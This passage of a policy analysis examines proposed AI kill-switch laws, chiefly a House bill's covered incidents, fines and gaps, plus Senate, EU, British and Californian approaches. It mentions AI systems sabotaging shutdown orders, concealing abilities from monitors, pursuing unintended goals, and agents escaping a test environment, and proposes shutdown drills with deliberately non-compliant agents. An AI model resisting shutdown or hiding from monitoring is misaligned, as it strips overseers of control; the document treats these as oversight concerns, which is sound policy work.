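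- shut the system down

The bill does not define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference. In practice, it requires the ability to stop runs and withdraw a service. It does not require anyone to remove every copy of the model, and a company that receives an emergency order must preserve the weights, presumably so that investigators can study them.

It applies to a system whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

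Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of four things outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
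- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second requires actual harm to someone. The fourth is very broad, since an agent that booked an unwanted hotel room while pursuing a mistaken goal might technically qualify.

Once the Secretary decides that an incident has occurred, the department can order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. The department would check compliance through audits or inspections.

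The fines are up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that barely met the revenue test would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days. A company that earned $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, could afford to keep paying, although the government could also ask a court to force it to comply.

The bill partly addresses safe states. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider gradual measures, such as slowing a system or moving services to a backup or an earlier version, as well as the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But the Secretary does not have to require any of these measures.

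#### What the bill leaves out

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems caused by the attack on Hugging Face and by Anthropic's two models, which the government "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down. It is doubtful that either case would have qualified under the bill's text. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began in an internal test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer might argue that the testing exemption ended when the agents left the test environment, but OpenAI still had not offered the model to others.

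In Anthropic's case, nobody had died, and Fable 5 had not sabotaged a shutdown or hidden anything, so it is hard to identify a covered incident. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, the law would also not cover a model as new as Fable was until the following year, even if it were the most capable in the world. The Secretary could change these definitions and probably should.

Copies outside the developer's control are a larger gap. The bill would not cover someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, because that person does not offer it to others, nor would it cover someone who stole a model. A large company that published its weights could not stop inference on other people's computers, and the bill leaves open whether the company would be breaking the law or would only have to stop the copies it ran itself. The bill falls far short of the global measures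 that RAND examined.

### Congress and the president

By 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. If it didn't pass by then, someone would have to introduce it again.

The Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, but would let the company decide whether to use it. Its sponsor, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass it quickly on 16 September by unanimous consent, a procedure that one senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses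 prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study would cause delay.

Paul's question is fair if a law covers every AI system, but a threshold like the House bill's would exclude most medical software. The weakness of Kennedy's bill is that it would leave the switch with the people who have the most to lose by using it.

Anthropic has been promoting its own draft. Tom's Hardware reports that the draft would let the government block a model's release if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. An independent evaluator would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and a federal judge would decide whether to block the release. The threshold for harm is higher than in the House bill, but the government could act before any harm occurred. Requiring a judge's decision would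 prevent a repeat of June, when one department acted alone, though it might delay action in an emergency.

Bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. They would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new department had written safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*).

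President Trump opposes most mandatory controls and has encouraged the industry to police itself. His Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licences for new models, but it does not settle whether there should be a power to stop a model after release. In June, his administration used export controls to stop two models. Democrats will control Congress from January, but the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on which ideas, including kill switches, could become law.

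### Europe, Britain and California

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI in medical devices or recruitment. Developers must design these systems so that the person in charge can bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. The wording is close to that of machinery standards. Developers do not have to comply yet.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations falls into this group. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not require a stop button for these models, but it lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Act's introduction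 also mentions models that copy themselves. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, which leaves a gap much like the one in the American bill.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so someone injured by a defective system can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. If the case is too technical for the victim to prove that the defect caused the injury, a court may presume that it did. Lawyers might well argue that a missing or broken emergency stop is a defect. But only individuals can claim, so the directive would not have helped Hugging Face. Compensation would also be useless after civilisational-scale harm, because the courts and the company that owed it might no longer exist.

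In September the British government rejected calls for a kill switch, Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The full headline refers to superintelligences created in the United States, and a British switch could not stop a model running there. Official British advice is that organisations should be able to shut down their agents, but the government has no plan to require a national kill switch.

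A 2024 California bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the copies they controlled, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2026 he issued an executive order asking experts for recommendations on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and on independent checks that the shutoffs work. Gulf News notes that the order does not establish that a reliable, universal shutoff exists. Some bills in Congress would override state rules on AI, which could limit what California does with the recommendations.

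### Product law and other kinds of law

These laws and proposals differ in what they take AI to be, and that affects which kind of shutdown they can bring about.

| Law or proposal | Treats AI as | Kind of shutdown | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A product | Stopping a run | Not yet in application |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A product | None, only compensation | Covers products marketed after 9 December |
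| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | A source of risk to society | Withdrawing or recalling a model | In force |
| US export controls | A strategic technology | Withdrawing a service | Used in June |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A security threat | Stopping runs, withdrawing a service | In committee |
| Sanders and Casar's bills | A technology to prohibit | Giving up superintelligence | In committee |

Product law fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because it depends on a known maker who can correct a fault. The American security bill allows for the possibility that a system might interfere with its own shutdown, as the people most worried about AI expect. But both rely on the developer to act, and none of these measures would give anyone a practical way to remove every copy of a published or stolen model.

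### What would settle the question

Independent inspectors could test whether emergency stops work by ordering developers, without warning, to stop a model. They would measure the time until the last run ended and record which layers had failed. Some of the agents should have instructions to keep working in harmless ways after the order, since a test with only obedient agents would check the equipment but not whether it can stop an agent that doesn't comply. The inspectors would also check whether hospitals and other customers had reached a safe state.

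If emergency stops kept working within minutes as models improved, Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in ordinary controls would look justified for systems that a developer runs itself. If stops failed more often against more capable agents, improving the stop mechanisms would not be enough, and governments would have a stronger case for limiting which systems companies may build. A shutdown law would need testing too, and the department in charge could practise issuing an order, hearing the company's objection and verifying the shutdown, ideally before a deadly emergency required it.
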